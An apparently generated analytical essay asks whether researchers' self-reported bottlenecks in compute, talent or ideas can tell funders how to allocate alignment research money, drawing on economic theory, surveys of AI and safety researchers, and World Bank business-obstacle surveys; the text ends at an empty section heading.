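# Can self-reported bottlenecks tell funders what actually limits alignment research progress?

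## What it means for research to be limited by compute, talent or ideas

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. AI companies do some of this research. Universities, nonprofits and independent researchers do much of the rest, and many of them depend on grants from philanthropists and governments. A funder with another million dollars could rent compute, the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Researchers often measure compute in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). The same money could instead pay salaries, train new researchers, or give experienced ones a few months to explore ideas without promising a result.

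The best choice depends on what currently limits the research, and the researchers seem the obvious people to ask. But judging their answers requires knowing what would make an answer such as "we are limited by compute" correct.

Judgements about what limits research already affect large grants. Coefficient Giving, the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety, recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. The funder also encourages its grantees to budget more for compute and salaries, as it explains in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

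### The funding outlook in late 2026

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list based heavily on best guesses, estimates that Longview Philanthropy's giving will rise from $60 million to $350 million over the same period, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. The list's entries total roughly $1.8 billion for 2026, up from a little over half a billion for 2025, but some money is counted twice because funders also give through one another.

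Much more funding may follow. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put its charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the share price of 23 November. That sum covers a company fund, shares that employees have pledged and the company's match. It excludes the founders' legally non-binding pledge to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects roughly $40 billion if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

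These forecasts could be far too high. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that the rich gave away about 1% to 1.5% a year in earlier waves of new wealth, while Ransohoff assumes about 10%. At the earlier rates, her $37 billion would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. No one has promised the money to alignment, either. Anthropic has named AI's effects on the labour market as one possible use of its fund, and it says much of its safety research will stay inside the company, as Olson noted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). Still, 5% of $37 billion would roughly equal the total that the funders in the bulletin expect to give this year.

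A funder with little money can pick the best few applications, but one with more money than good applications has to decide whether to expand compute, talent or ideas. *The Absorption Problem*, an essay on the charity sector as a whole, argues that most organisations could not credibly claim to be able to spend much larger sums both well and quickly.

### Compute, talent and ideas as inputs

Economists describe research as a form of production that turns inputs into new knowledge. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies this to AI. It treats computing hardware as capital, which produces nothing until people use it, and the number of people working in AI research as labour. A third term, productivity, can't be observed directly and covers whatever the first two leave unexplained. This term would include much of what researchers mean by "ideas".

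Talent is the time of people able to do the research, and different kinds of researchers cannot freely replace each other. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of hiring documents, forecasts that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while senior researchers who could supervise them remain hard to find. A group can therefore receive many good applications and still be short of talent because it lacks supervisors.

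"Ideas" here means questions, methods and research plans good enough to justify an experiment. Research both uses them up and produces them, so they are hard to count.

Money helps research only through what it buys, so it belongs on a separate list from compute, talent and ideas. It readily buys compute, and also researchers' time if suitable people exist. A funder can't buy good ideas to order, but can pay for free time, workshops, mentors or training that might lead to them, and then wait. The Alignment Project, a £27 million fund under UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, supports things a grant can pay for, namely the "people, time, compute and collaboration" needed to test ideas at scale.

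AI systems now make it harder to separate compute from talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI running on compute does part of the work and only humans can do a shrinking share of the tasks. Because the tasks in the model complement one another, cheap AI labour on some of them makes the remaining human work more valuable. A grant for compute may then buy experiments or something close to an assistant's time, and a researcher who answers "compute" in a survey could mean either.

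### A worked example

Suppose each experiment a group runs needs one researcher-month and 1,000 GPU-hours. The group has 10 researcher-months and 6,000 GPU-hours. It has enough compute for only six experiments, so four researcher-months are left over. The number of experiments it can run is the smaller of L and C/1,000, where L is its researcher-months and C is its GPU-hours.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. Suppose a lab has enough compute for six experiments and enough researchers to run a seventh. Another 1,000 GPU-hours would allow that seventh experiment, so the marginal product of a GPU-hour is a thousandth of an experiment. Another researcher would add nothing. Compute is therefore the binding constraint, or bottleneck, which means that more of it would raise output now, while more of the other inputs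 would add little or nothing.

A shadow price is what one more unit of a limited input would be worth to its user, whether or not the input has a market price. If a group limited only by compute values a 1,000-GPU-hour experiment at $20,000, its shadow price for a GPU-hour is $20, even if a cloud provider charges $3. Its shadow price for a researcher-month is zero, whatever the salary, because more researcher time would not let it run more experiments.

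If the group had 12,000 GPU-hours instead, it would run ten experiments and leave 2,000 GPU-hours unused, because it would have too few researchers to run more. One more researcher-month would then be worth $20,000, even though the staff hasn't changed. With exactly 10,000 GPU-hours, the group would need more of both compute and researchers to run more experiments. If it had only five experiments worth running, buying more of either wouldn't help directly, though the spare researchers could look for a sixth.

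In development economics, *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed a method for choosing economic reforms based on this idea. Rodrik explains in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* that some constraints are more limiting than others, and that a sensible strategy looks for the most serious. This is good advice for a group that needs its inputs in fixed proportions, at least until the shortage ends.

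Most groups have some room to adjust the recipe. With plenty of compute, a researcher can try many settings automatically instead of working out which one to try. With plenty of staff time, the group can design smaller experiments. A simple formula for such partial substitution takes output as the square root of L × C/1,000, which again gives ten experiments for 10 researcher-months and 10,000 GPU-hours. Let a researcher-month cost $15,000 and a GPU-hour $3, both round figures for illustration. Then $15,000 buys either one researcher-month or 5,000 GPU-hours, with these results for a group that starts with 10 researcher-months:

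| Recipe and compute at the start | Experiments now | Gain from one more researcher-month | Gain from 5,000 more GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 6,000 GPU-hours | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Fixed, 12,000 GPU-hours | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjustable, 6,000 GPU-hours | 7.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Adjustable, 12,000 GPU-hours | 11.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

In the last row, one more researcher-month adds 0.53 of an experiment and 1,000 more GPU-hours add 0.45, so a member of the group could fairly call researchers the scarcer input. Yet $15,000 adds about four times as many experiments when spent on compute, because a researcher-month costs $15,000 and 1,000 GPU-hours cost only $3,000. At $15 per GPU-hour, the researcher would add more per dollar. The funder needs to know each input's marginal product divided by its price, and can't work that out from knowing only which input is scarcest.

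The table also shows that with 12,000 GPU-hours, extra compute is useless if the recipe is fixed but the better buy if it can change. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for a fixed recipe, one for the square-root formula, and higher for inputs that replace each other more easily. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on AI firms to estimate an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted compute itself, but about zero when they counted how many experiments near the scale of frontier models the compute could support. They warn that firms choose staff and compute together, which can bias such estimates, and that they treated all labour as equal in quality. Small alignment groups may also differ from these firms. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes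 an elasticity of one, but adds that if scientists are harder to replace, the best plan may put more money into them.

The size of the grant also matters. Under the fixed recipe, the group with 6,000 GPU-hours truthfully reports that compute is its bottleneck, but $12,000 buys the 4,000 GPU-hours it lacks. After that, each experiment costs $18,000, of which $15,000 is salary. About $823,000 of a million-dollar grant should therefore go to salaries, provided the group can find people to hire at that price.

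### Three questions that surveys run together

A question about bottlenecks can mean at least three things to the person who answers it:

- What matters most to the success of the research?
- What is scarcest now?
- What should the next dollar buy?

The group with 6,000 GPU-hours could answer "ideas" to the first question, because no amount of compute can make a poorly chosen experiment worthwhile. Its answer to the second is "compute". Its answer to the third is compute for the first $12,000 and mostly salaries after that. All of these answers are right, but a questionnaire that allows only one answer would record whichever one the respondent happened to have in mind.

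People in the field talk past each other in the same way. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) says that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted that grantmakers were scarce, because there were about 50 for an estimated 1,400 full-time AI safety workers, or one for every 28. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues replied that this ratio was not very informative. Muehlhauser's figure is at least an estimate of what one more grantmaker would add, but it measures dollars moved rather than the research they pay for, and it comes from an advertisement for the job.

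### One group's limit and the whole field's

What limits one group may not limit the field. If a group short of senior researchers hires one from another group, the shortage moves to the other group, and the field gains only if that person achieves more in the new post. Compute is different because cloud providers sell to the whole economy, so one alignment group's order barely reduces what is available to others. Training newcomers takes a group's time and money, and much of the benefit goes to whoever hires them later.

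Research groups also start with different resources. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, says that work requiring frontier models and large amounts of compute is often difficult for independent researchers and well suited to the big laboratories. Averaging the bottlenecks reported by both groups could produce a result that describes neither.

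A group can be short of money even when the field has plenty. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post named five organisations that, in his view, could each put an extra $10 million to good use, and asked how that could be true while money sat in accounts. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might want a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer. Its extra projects might be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. Or its request might be waiting for staff with time to look at it. In that last case, the organisation is right to say it needs money, but a larger budget at the funder would not help until someone there could read the application.

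### Stated and revealed preferences

Funders can ask researchers what they want, or infer it from choices in which researchers give something up. Economists call the first a stated preference and the second a revealed preference. A group leader who ticks "compute" on a survey form has stated a preference. One who leaves a post vacant and spends the salary on GPU-hours has revealed a preference for that compute over that hire at current prices. However, a funder can infer preferences only among the options that were open. If the grant's rules forbid moving salary money into compute, a leader who wants compute just as much can't show it through spending. Neither kind of preference establishes the marginal product of compute, since a group can ask for more, pay for it out of its own budget, and still be mistaken about what it will add.

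## What researchers have said in surveys

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States how compute, data and talent affected their work. It asked the same people several differently worded questions about these inputs, so the results also show how much the wording affects the answers. Surveys of the AI safety field are smaller, and few ask respondents to weigh compute against people or money.

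### Whom CSET asked

For their survey of AI researchers in *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) collected email addresses for 27,172 authors who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at a US institution. They also drew about 5,000 LinkedIn profiles at random from people with machine-learning jobs or technical roles at AI start-ups, and found email addresses for 3,894 of them. They used a screening question to keep only people who work on AI systems at least some of the time.

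The team analysed all 410 complete and 123 partial responses, which together equal about 1.7% of the addresses on the list. People who felt strongly about compute may have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they were busy running experiments, and the results don't show which. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government. The median respondent took eight minutes.

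CSET also collected 47 responses by sharing the survey through its own networks. It left them out of the main analysis and found that including them did not change the core results. Ethics-board restrictions prevent CSET from releasing the raw answers, so outsiders can't group them differently.

CSET's survey ran mainly in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, and large language models have since changed what many AI researchers need. The survey also did not specifically sample alignment researchers. Its results are good evidence about wording but weaker evidence about what limits alignment research in 2026.

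### How the ranking moved with the question

CSET asked respondents to pick the project from the previous five years that they thought had contributed most to progress in their field, and to rate how important various factors had been to its success. Ninety per cent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for unique data.

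Respondents rated each factor separately, so they could give top marks to all of them. The phrases were also poorly matched, because hardly any research project succeeds without skill, while many succeed with little compute. A researcher whose project would have failed without four GPUs could truthfully say that *large amounts* of compute were unimportant.

CSET then asked people what their first spending priority would be if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Hiring was the choice of 52%, while about a fifth chose compute and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data. This question is closer to a funder's problem because the options compete for the same money. However, the 52% combines two options, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers", while compute had only one.

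"First priority" is also ambiguous. The leader of the compute-limited group in the earlier worked example could name compute because the group would buy it first, or people because the group would spend the most on them.

The answers changed again when CSET asked how often, over the past two years, respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned projects because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. They had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. They had also revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, but the difference between compute and researchers was not significant. While 76% had revised a project at least sometimes because of insufficient compute, 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

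A reader could cite the 76% alone to argue that compute shortages are everywhere, or the 43% alone to argue that many researchers have enough. Both figures can be right if researchers can often shrink an experiment to fit the GPUs they have, for instance by using a smaller model. They may find it harder to carry on without a dataset or a colleague who knows the method. But the frequency of revisions doesn't show how much they harm the research. One respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for limited experiments when the reason was a lack of compute.

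Another respondent avoided the problem: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Researchers who choose projects this way will rarely report rejecting or revising a project for lack of compute, even if more compute would lead them to do quite different work.

When CSET turned from the respondents' own projects to the whole field, compute moved to the top. It asked how strongly they agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress over the past decade, and would drive it over the next. These shares strongly agreed:

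| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Of the respondents, 90% thought talent had been very important to their own best project, but only 32% strongly agreed that more researchers had driven the field forward. Both can be true, since a project can depend on one skilled person while the field gains little from a larger headcount. A funder who reads both answers as measures of "talent" would miss this difference.

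*The AI innovation race*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, misreads the table by presenting the 59% as the share of respondents who thought compute was the main driver of progress. Respondents did not have to choose just one factor, and the figures for the past decade add up to 202%. The summary also repeats CSET's caution that researchers' answers may reflect some self-interest and self-importance. Researchers themselves produce better algorithms, the factor they expect to matter most in future.

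Finally, CSET asked which of five kinds of government help would be useful, and respondents could choose more than one. They chose grants most often (325 times), followed by compute (268), data (238), technical staff (148), and guidelines and standards (124). They chose compute more often than data or staff, even though they had more often dropped projects for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer flexible help. A grant can pay for almost anything, and compute can run any experiment, but government technical staff might be outsiders whom the researchers had not vetted. Researchers who badly need staff may therefore still not want the staff a government offers.

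The comparison between academia and industry depended on whether compute was measured in money or GPU-hours. Academics reported spending significantly less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but not using significantly fewer GPU-hours. Many academics use hardware that their university has already paid for, so some may have entered its cost as zero. An hour on an older chip also provides less computation than an hour on a new one. Academics more often said that their need for compute had outgrown their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the coming decade. In both sectors, the people who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough.

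CSET concluded that the researchers it surveyed are not "primarily or exclusively constrained by compute access", and advised policymakers to support both compute and talent. The answers about hiring and dropped projects support this conclusion for the average respondent in 2022, but they don't show how much more research anyone would have done with additional compute.

### Surveys that asked only about compute

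*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked researchers in natural language processing how often they thought extra resources could make their work more valuable. About a third (31.4%) answered never or rarely, 34.3% sometimes, and 34.3% often or always. This is closer to a question about marginal product than most of CSET's questions were. But it gave no price for the compute and no alternative use for the money, so a researcher could answer "always" and still prefer to spend the money on an assistant.

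Of the 229 respondents who said how many GPUs they could use, 15 had access to more than 100 each, and together those 15 had 85.6% of the total. Almost no one in the sample had close to the average number of GPUs.

Academics sounded unhappier in an April 2024 survey about compute budgets, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The survey found that 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower, which the paper interprets as meaning that some experiments they wanted to run were prohibitively expensive. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 academic survey, apparently the same one, in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

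The invitation to the April 2024 survey spread through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. Academics with too few GPUs had more reason to answer it than those with plenty, so the 66% figure may overstate how common the complaint is. The results still suggest that many academics could not run the experiments they wanted, but they can't show whether compute was scarcer for them than students, time or ideas.

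Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts in 2019 how unlimited compute would affect AI progress, and most predicted an increase of at least 50%. Gelles and colleagues point out that the survey included no comparable question about data or talent.

### Surveys that asked only about talent

In the safety field, the questions more often assume a shortage of people. Before a 2023 meeting of leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, the organisers wrote to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. One of the main questions was "What talent is AI safety most bottlenecked by?" An expert who thought the field mainly lacked compute could not say so when answering this question.

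Justen, Base and Li report that, among the groups listed, respondents most wanted more information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising machine-learning PhD students. The organisers warn that the sample represents experts whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism know well, and that people filled in the survey quickly. The organisers also asked an open question about what was going badly in AI safety, and individual replies included too much funding, too little time, unhelpful research and a lack of workable plans. Nobody voted on these complaints, so they can't be ranked, but they extend well beyond a shortage of talent.

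MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, looked at talent in more detail in 2024, when yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others for 30 minutes to two hours each. They found that a claim they had often heard, that AI safety mainly lacks research leadership, was only partly accurate and applied mostly to mid-sized organisations.

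They divided researchers into "Connectors", who develop new research directions; "Iterators", who run experiments quickly; and "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Safety teams at AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff most wanted Iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted Connectors, because a small organisation usually forms around its founder's idea and needs people to carry it out.

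A commenter on the MATS report thought its method could not show whether the field has enough ideas, and compared it to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation that doesn't yet exist can't report that it lacks a founder. The interviews also gave some sign that good ideas are scarce. When MATS asked one interviewee whether another "big ideas" person would help, the interviewee replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people do not have good ones. Although the interviews were about talent, yams and colleagues observed that organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money.

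MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reported the same shortage of senior supervisors as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even at technical organisations that have funding. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts. It trains people for these jobs and raises donations to do so, so it has a reason to find a talent shortage. Its findings are more useful to a funder choosing between junior training and senior supervision than to one choosing between people and compute.

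*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and talent specialists. People with an average of 15 years' experience described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. The shortage of supervisors could explain why employers call talent scarce while capable applicants struggle to find jobs.

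### The 2026 summit

In 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk (threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) reported broad agreement that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety. They published this alongside a February survey of attendees, 59 of whom had agreed to share their answers, but they based it on themes they found in attendees' memos, not on the survey. They did not count how many memos supported the conclusion or disagreed with it.

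The survey asked about the chance of catastrophe, when human-level AI would arrive, and which problems deserved more resources. Respondents rated whether people tackling existential risks should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources towards each of several risks, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Humans using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

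In another question, respondents could choose up to three sub-fields that they thought most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which placed it tenth of 14. These answers could affect how much a funder gives to alignment, but they don't show whether to spend the money on compute or salaries.

One critic argued that the organisers had arrived at a consensus by inviting people partly because they shared a set of views, and by giving them memos by prominent members of that group before polling them. He guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another critic listed five groups with distinct outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

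One of the organisers accepted that the summit selected for concern about existential risk, but he thought many people had probably completed the survey before they read the memos. This is a reasonable defence of the survey answers, though not of the claim about talent, which came from the memos.

The phrase "on the current margin" also caused trouble. The first critic suspected that some respondents took it to mean that total resources could grow, and so asked for more of nearly everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, which would have forced them to rate something lower. At least one respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support, and so scored them mainly by how neglected they seemed. If people read the phrase in both ways, the average combines support for expanding the field with support for moving resources within it. The 2023 organisers had reduced this problem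 by asking people to put no more than four groups in the "much more" column.

### When the list of possible answers changes

The survey closest to a funder's question came from Prolific, a company that supplies human feedback to AI developers. It screened more than 320 AI practitioners and kept 121 with hands-on experience. *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that 30% of them named problems with human feedback as their biggest bottleneck in advancing safety and alignment work, while 24% named evaluation, 22% gaps in the theory of how models work, and 15% compute and resource constraints.

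This is the only one of these surveys to ask directly for the main bottleneck in alignment work and offer compute as an answer. But Prolific selected respondents for practical experience with AI and didn't require them to do alignment research. None of the four leading answers was a shortage of researchers. A respondent who needed an expert to design evaluations might have chosen feedback, evaluation or resources, and a different list of options could easily have changed which answer was most common. Prolific also profits when developers decide they need better human feedback, though that doesn't make the answers false.

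*Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026) concerns research with human participants, so its list of barriers did not include compute. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mostly through a conference on the subject, and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents rated how much each of 12 barriers had affected their involvement in research with human participants, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. The 32 technical researchers also rated lack of time highest, at 2.7.

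A lack of time is hard to classify as a shortage of compute, talent or ideas. A busy academic may need an assistant, less teaching or a faster ethics review, and a funder would have to respond differently to each. The interviews show why funding also ranked high. One participant had to give up a neuroscience-based study estimated to cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Respondents who write only computational papers might rank funding much lower.

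Compute did come out ahead in Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, in August and September 2025. Eleven interviewees named compute as a possible limit and five named data. But the question was what might hold back AI systems that automate AI research, not what was holding back the researchers' own work. One participant said that human time was currently "a very key constraint on progress" but would stop being one once AI could do the research.

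Compute was the input named most often in these interviews, but counting named inputs leaves out what participants said about ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research and carrying it out, and many expected coming up with it to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

Counts from open interviews need careful interpretation. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports 17 interviews with safety experts, explains that interviewees who didn't express a view don't necessarily disagree with it, because the subject may never have come up. So the 11 mentions of compute don't mean that the other 14 interviewees thought it was plentiful.

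The best-known survey of alignment researchers is the least useful for this choice. In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, recruited about 125 of them, almost all through a post on the forum LessWrong, and asked how far they agreed with statements about the field. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track to succeed, or that current work covered the plausible approaches well.

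That could point to a shortage of ideas, or equally to a shortage of money or staff to pursue the ideas people already have, and the seven key results don't show which is more likely. AE Studio, which says it is particularly interested in pursuing neglected approaches, took the answers as support for funding them. It also asked respondents to predict one another's views. They predicted well which research directions the community favours, but wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years. People asked what limits "the field" may be similarly wrong about their colleagues' needs, so a funder would do better to ask respondents what limits their own projects.

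The table below lists the survey questions. None of them is about how much more research a given sum would produce if spent on each input.

| Who answered | What they were asked | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Gelles and colleagues: US AI researchers, 2022 | Importance of each factor to their most significant project | Talent |
| Same survey | First priority if the project's budget doubled | People |
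| Same survey | Reasons for rejecting or abandoning projects | Data and people, with no significant difference between them |
| Same survey | Reasons for revising projects | Data |
| Same survey | Drivers of AI progress, past and next decade | Compute for the past, algorithms for the future |
| Same survey | Useful forms of government help | Grants, then compute |
| *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*: language-processing researchers | How often more resources could make their work more valuable | No ranking; about a third said often or always |
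| *$100K or 100 Days*: academic AI researchers, 2024 | Satisfaction with their computing cluster | No ranking; 66% gave 3 out of 5 or less |
| Justen and colleagues: 19 safety experts, 2023 | Which talent the field most lacks | Information security experts |
| yams and colleagues: 31 people in AI safety, 2024 | Talent needs | Iterators; Amplifiers in organisations of 10 to 30 staff |
| MATS: 23 managers, research leads and funders, 2025 | Talent needs and hiring constraints | Senior supervisors |
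| Berg and colleagues: about 125 alignment researchers, 2024 | Agreement with statements about the field | No ranking of inputs |
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Which risks should get more resources | No ranking of inputs; AI-enabled human takeover led |
| Memos by attendees of the same summit | No set question | Talent, according to the organisers |
| Bhatia: 121 AI practitioners, 2026 | Biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work | Human feedback |
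| Bo and colleagues: 93 safety and ethics researchers, 2026 | Barriers to research with human participants | Time, then funding |
| Field and colleagues: 25 AI researchers, 2025 | What could limit the automation of AI research | Compute, by number of mentions |

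## What a complaint about a shortage measures

When a researcher says that compute limits her work, she could mean that she has little compute or that she would gain a lot from having more, even if she is honest and understands her work well. A theorist with one GPU may have all she needs, while a team with a thousand GPUs may be able to do much more with another thousand.

Economists have examined this ambiguity most closely in surveys of businesses. Since the late 1990s, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) have asked managers in many countries to rate how much electricity, skills, corruption and other conditions obstruct their business, from 0 (no obstacle) to 4 (very severe obstacle). Policymakers use the results to decide what to fix first. Analysts also turn surveys of the business climate into indices that compare countries and show where each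 is lacking, as *Diagnostics for industrialisation* (2022) explains.

Carlin, Schaffer and Seabright argue in *Soviet power plus electrification* that a bad score for electricity measures how much profit the firm loses because the supply isn't better, rather than the quality of the supply itself.

### From lost profit to a survey score

Their argument starts with a firm that cannot change its electricity supply. The firm's output is A × F(L, B), where L is its labour, B is the quality of the supply and A is its productivity. All firms in a country share the same B, but A differs from firm to firm. Each firm hires the amount of labour that maximises its profit, and π(A, B) is that maximum profit.

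When a manager rates electricity as an obstacle, the theory assumes that she compares the firm's actual profit with what it would earn if the supply were good enough to stop being a problem. Carlin and colleagues call the difference the reported cost, R:

R = π(A, B without the obstacle) − π(A, actual B)

The shadow price of B, written λ, is the extra profit per unit of a small improvement in the supply. The firm has already chosen its most profitable workforce, so adjusting it slightly barely changes profit. Nearly all the gain comes from the better supply itself, so λ equals A times the extra F that one more unit of B produces. Economists call this shortcut the envelope theorem.

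A worse supply raises λ, because the first improvements help most. Higher productivity raises it too, since λ contains A as a multiplier. A more productive firm also hires more workers, who all stand idle in a power cut, and this raises λ further. (If workers could easily do without electricity, the extra hiring would pull the other way.)

Two factories on the same grid might each lose 200 working hours a year to power cuts. If one earns a profit of $50 an hour and the other $500, the cuts cost them $10,000 and $100,000 a year. The more productive factory therefore has reason to report a worse obstacle, although both have the same power supply.

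This prediction assumes that managers judge a loss by the amount of money involved. If both factories would otherwise run for 2,000 hours a year, each loses a tenth of its profit, and managers who judge by percentage would tick the same box. Similarly, a researcher who says that compute is "a major obstacle" may mean that the field loses a lot of research, or that she loses a large share of her own small output.

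Comparisons between countries can be even more misleading. *Institutions matter for growth*, a plain-language VoxEU article by the same economists about their work, gives the hypothetical example of asking firms about internet access. Firms in a rich country, where many depend on the internet, may well complain about it, while firms in a poor country that have never used it will say it is no obstacle. The rich country would then score worse despite having better internet.

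Even a manager who thinks in money gives an answer closer to R than to λ, and a funder may need λ. In the earlier example, the group with 6,000 GPU-hours could run four more experiments, worth $20,000 each, if compute stopped being an obstacle. Its R is therefore $80,000, before subtracting the cost of the compute. A similar group with 9,000 GPU-hours could run only one more, so its R is $20,000. Yet the next GPU-hour is worth $20 to either group, so a funder with only a few hundred GPU-hours to give would do equally well giving them to either one.

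### What the business surveys found

*Business environment constraints in the third decade of transition* (Carlin and Schaffer, 2016) compares a 2008 round of the survey, covering about 11,000 firms in 29 formerly communist countries, with a 2012–14 round covering about 14,500. Carlin and Schaffer had no direct measure of productivity, so they used firms' size and growth as rough substitutes.

In the later round, larger firms reported worse obstacles in seven of 13 areas, including electricity, skills and courts. The differences were modest. Carlin and Schaffer estimate that a firm with 300 employees would rate skills about 0.27 points higher as an obstacle than a firm with 30, and electricity about 0.1 points higher. Firms that had added permanent staff over the previous three years complained more about skills, transport, access to land, tax administration and customs than firms whose headcount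 had not changed. Firms in big cities complained more about skills, customs and corruption, even though Carlin and Schaffer expect public services to be better there than in the countryside.

Some of the results fit the theory less well. Firms that had cut staff also complained more than stable firms about skills, corruption and the courts, and for skills the gap was slightly larger than the one between growing and stable firms. Carlin and Schaffer suggest that these obstacles hinder firms that need to restructure. Managers of struggling firms may also look for something outside the firm to blame. *The Business Environment in the Transition* (Carlin and Schaffer, 2012), an earlier analysis of manufacturers in about 110 countries, found that larger firms reported worse problems with skills, customs, labour regulation and courts. But larger firms reported less trouble getting land, and size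 made no clear difference to complaints about electricity, the theory's standard example.

More strikingly, all thirteen average scores fell between 2008 and 2012–14. Skills fell from 2.09 to 1.23, electricity from 2.02 to 1.16, and courts from 1.47 to 0.50. These are estimates for the same kind of firm in both rounds, a private manufacturer with 30 employees and no recent change in staff, so a different mix of firms doesn't explain the drop. If the scores measured supply, workers' skills, power grids and courts would all have improved greatly within a few years.

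Carlin and Schaffer warn against that conclusion. The financial crisis had slowed the growth of firms' markets, and a firm with few orders loses less from a shortage of skilled workers. The scores can't show how much of the fall came from weaker demand rather than real improvement. The ranking changed less than the scores did, with skills slipping from first place to second, behind corruption.

The opposite had happened during the boom before the crisis. In surveys from 2002 to 2005, firms in formerly communist countries ranked electricity near the bottom of their list of obstacles. By 2007–09 they ranked it among the worst. National statistics still showed these countries ahead of others with similar incomes in infrastructure and education. Carlin and colleagues think some of what the planners had built was wearing out and some no longer suited the needs of growing private firms, but they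 could not separate the two effects with their data.

Complaints about compute could likewise rise or fall even if each group has as much compute as before. If a new research method makes large experiments more useful, more groups will report a shortage. If funders cut salaries across the field, fewer groups will have the staff to use extra compute, and complaints may fall.

### Why the scores predict performance poorly

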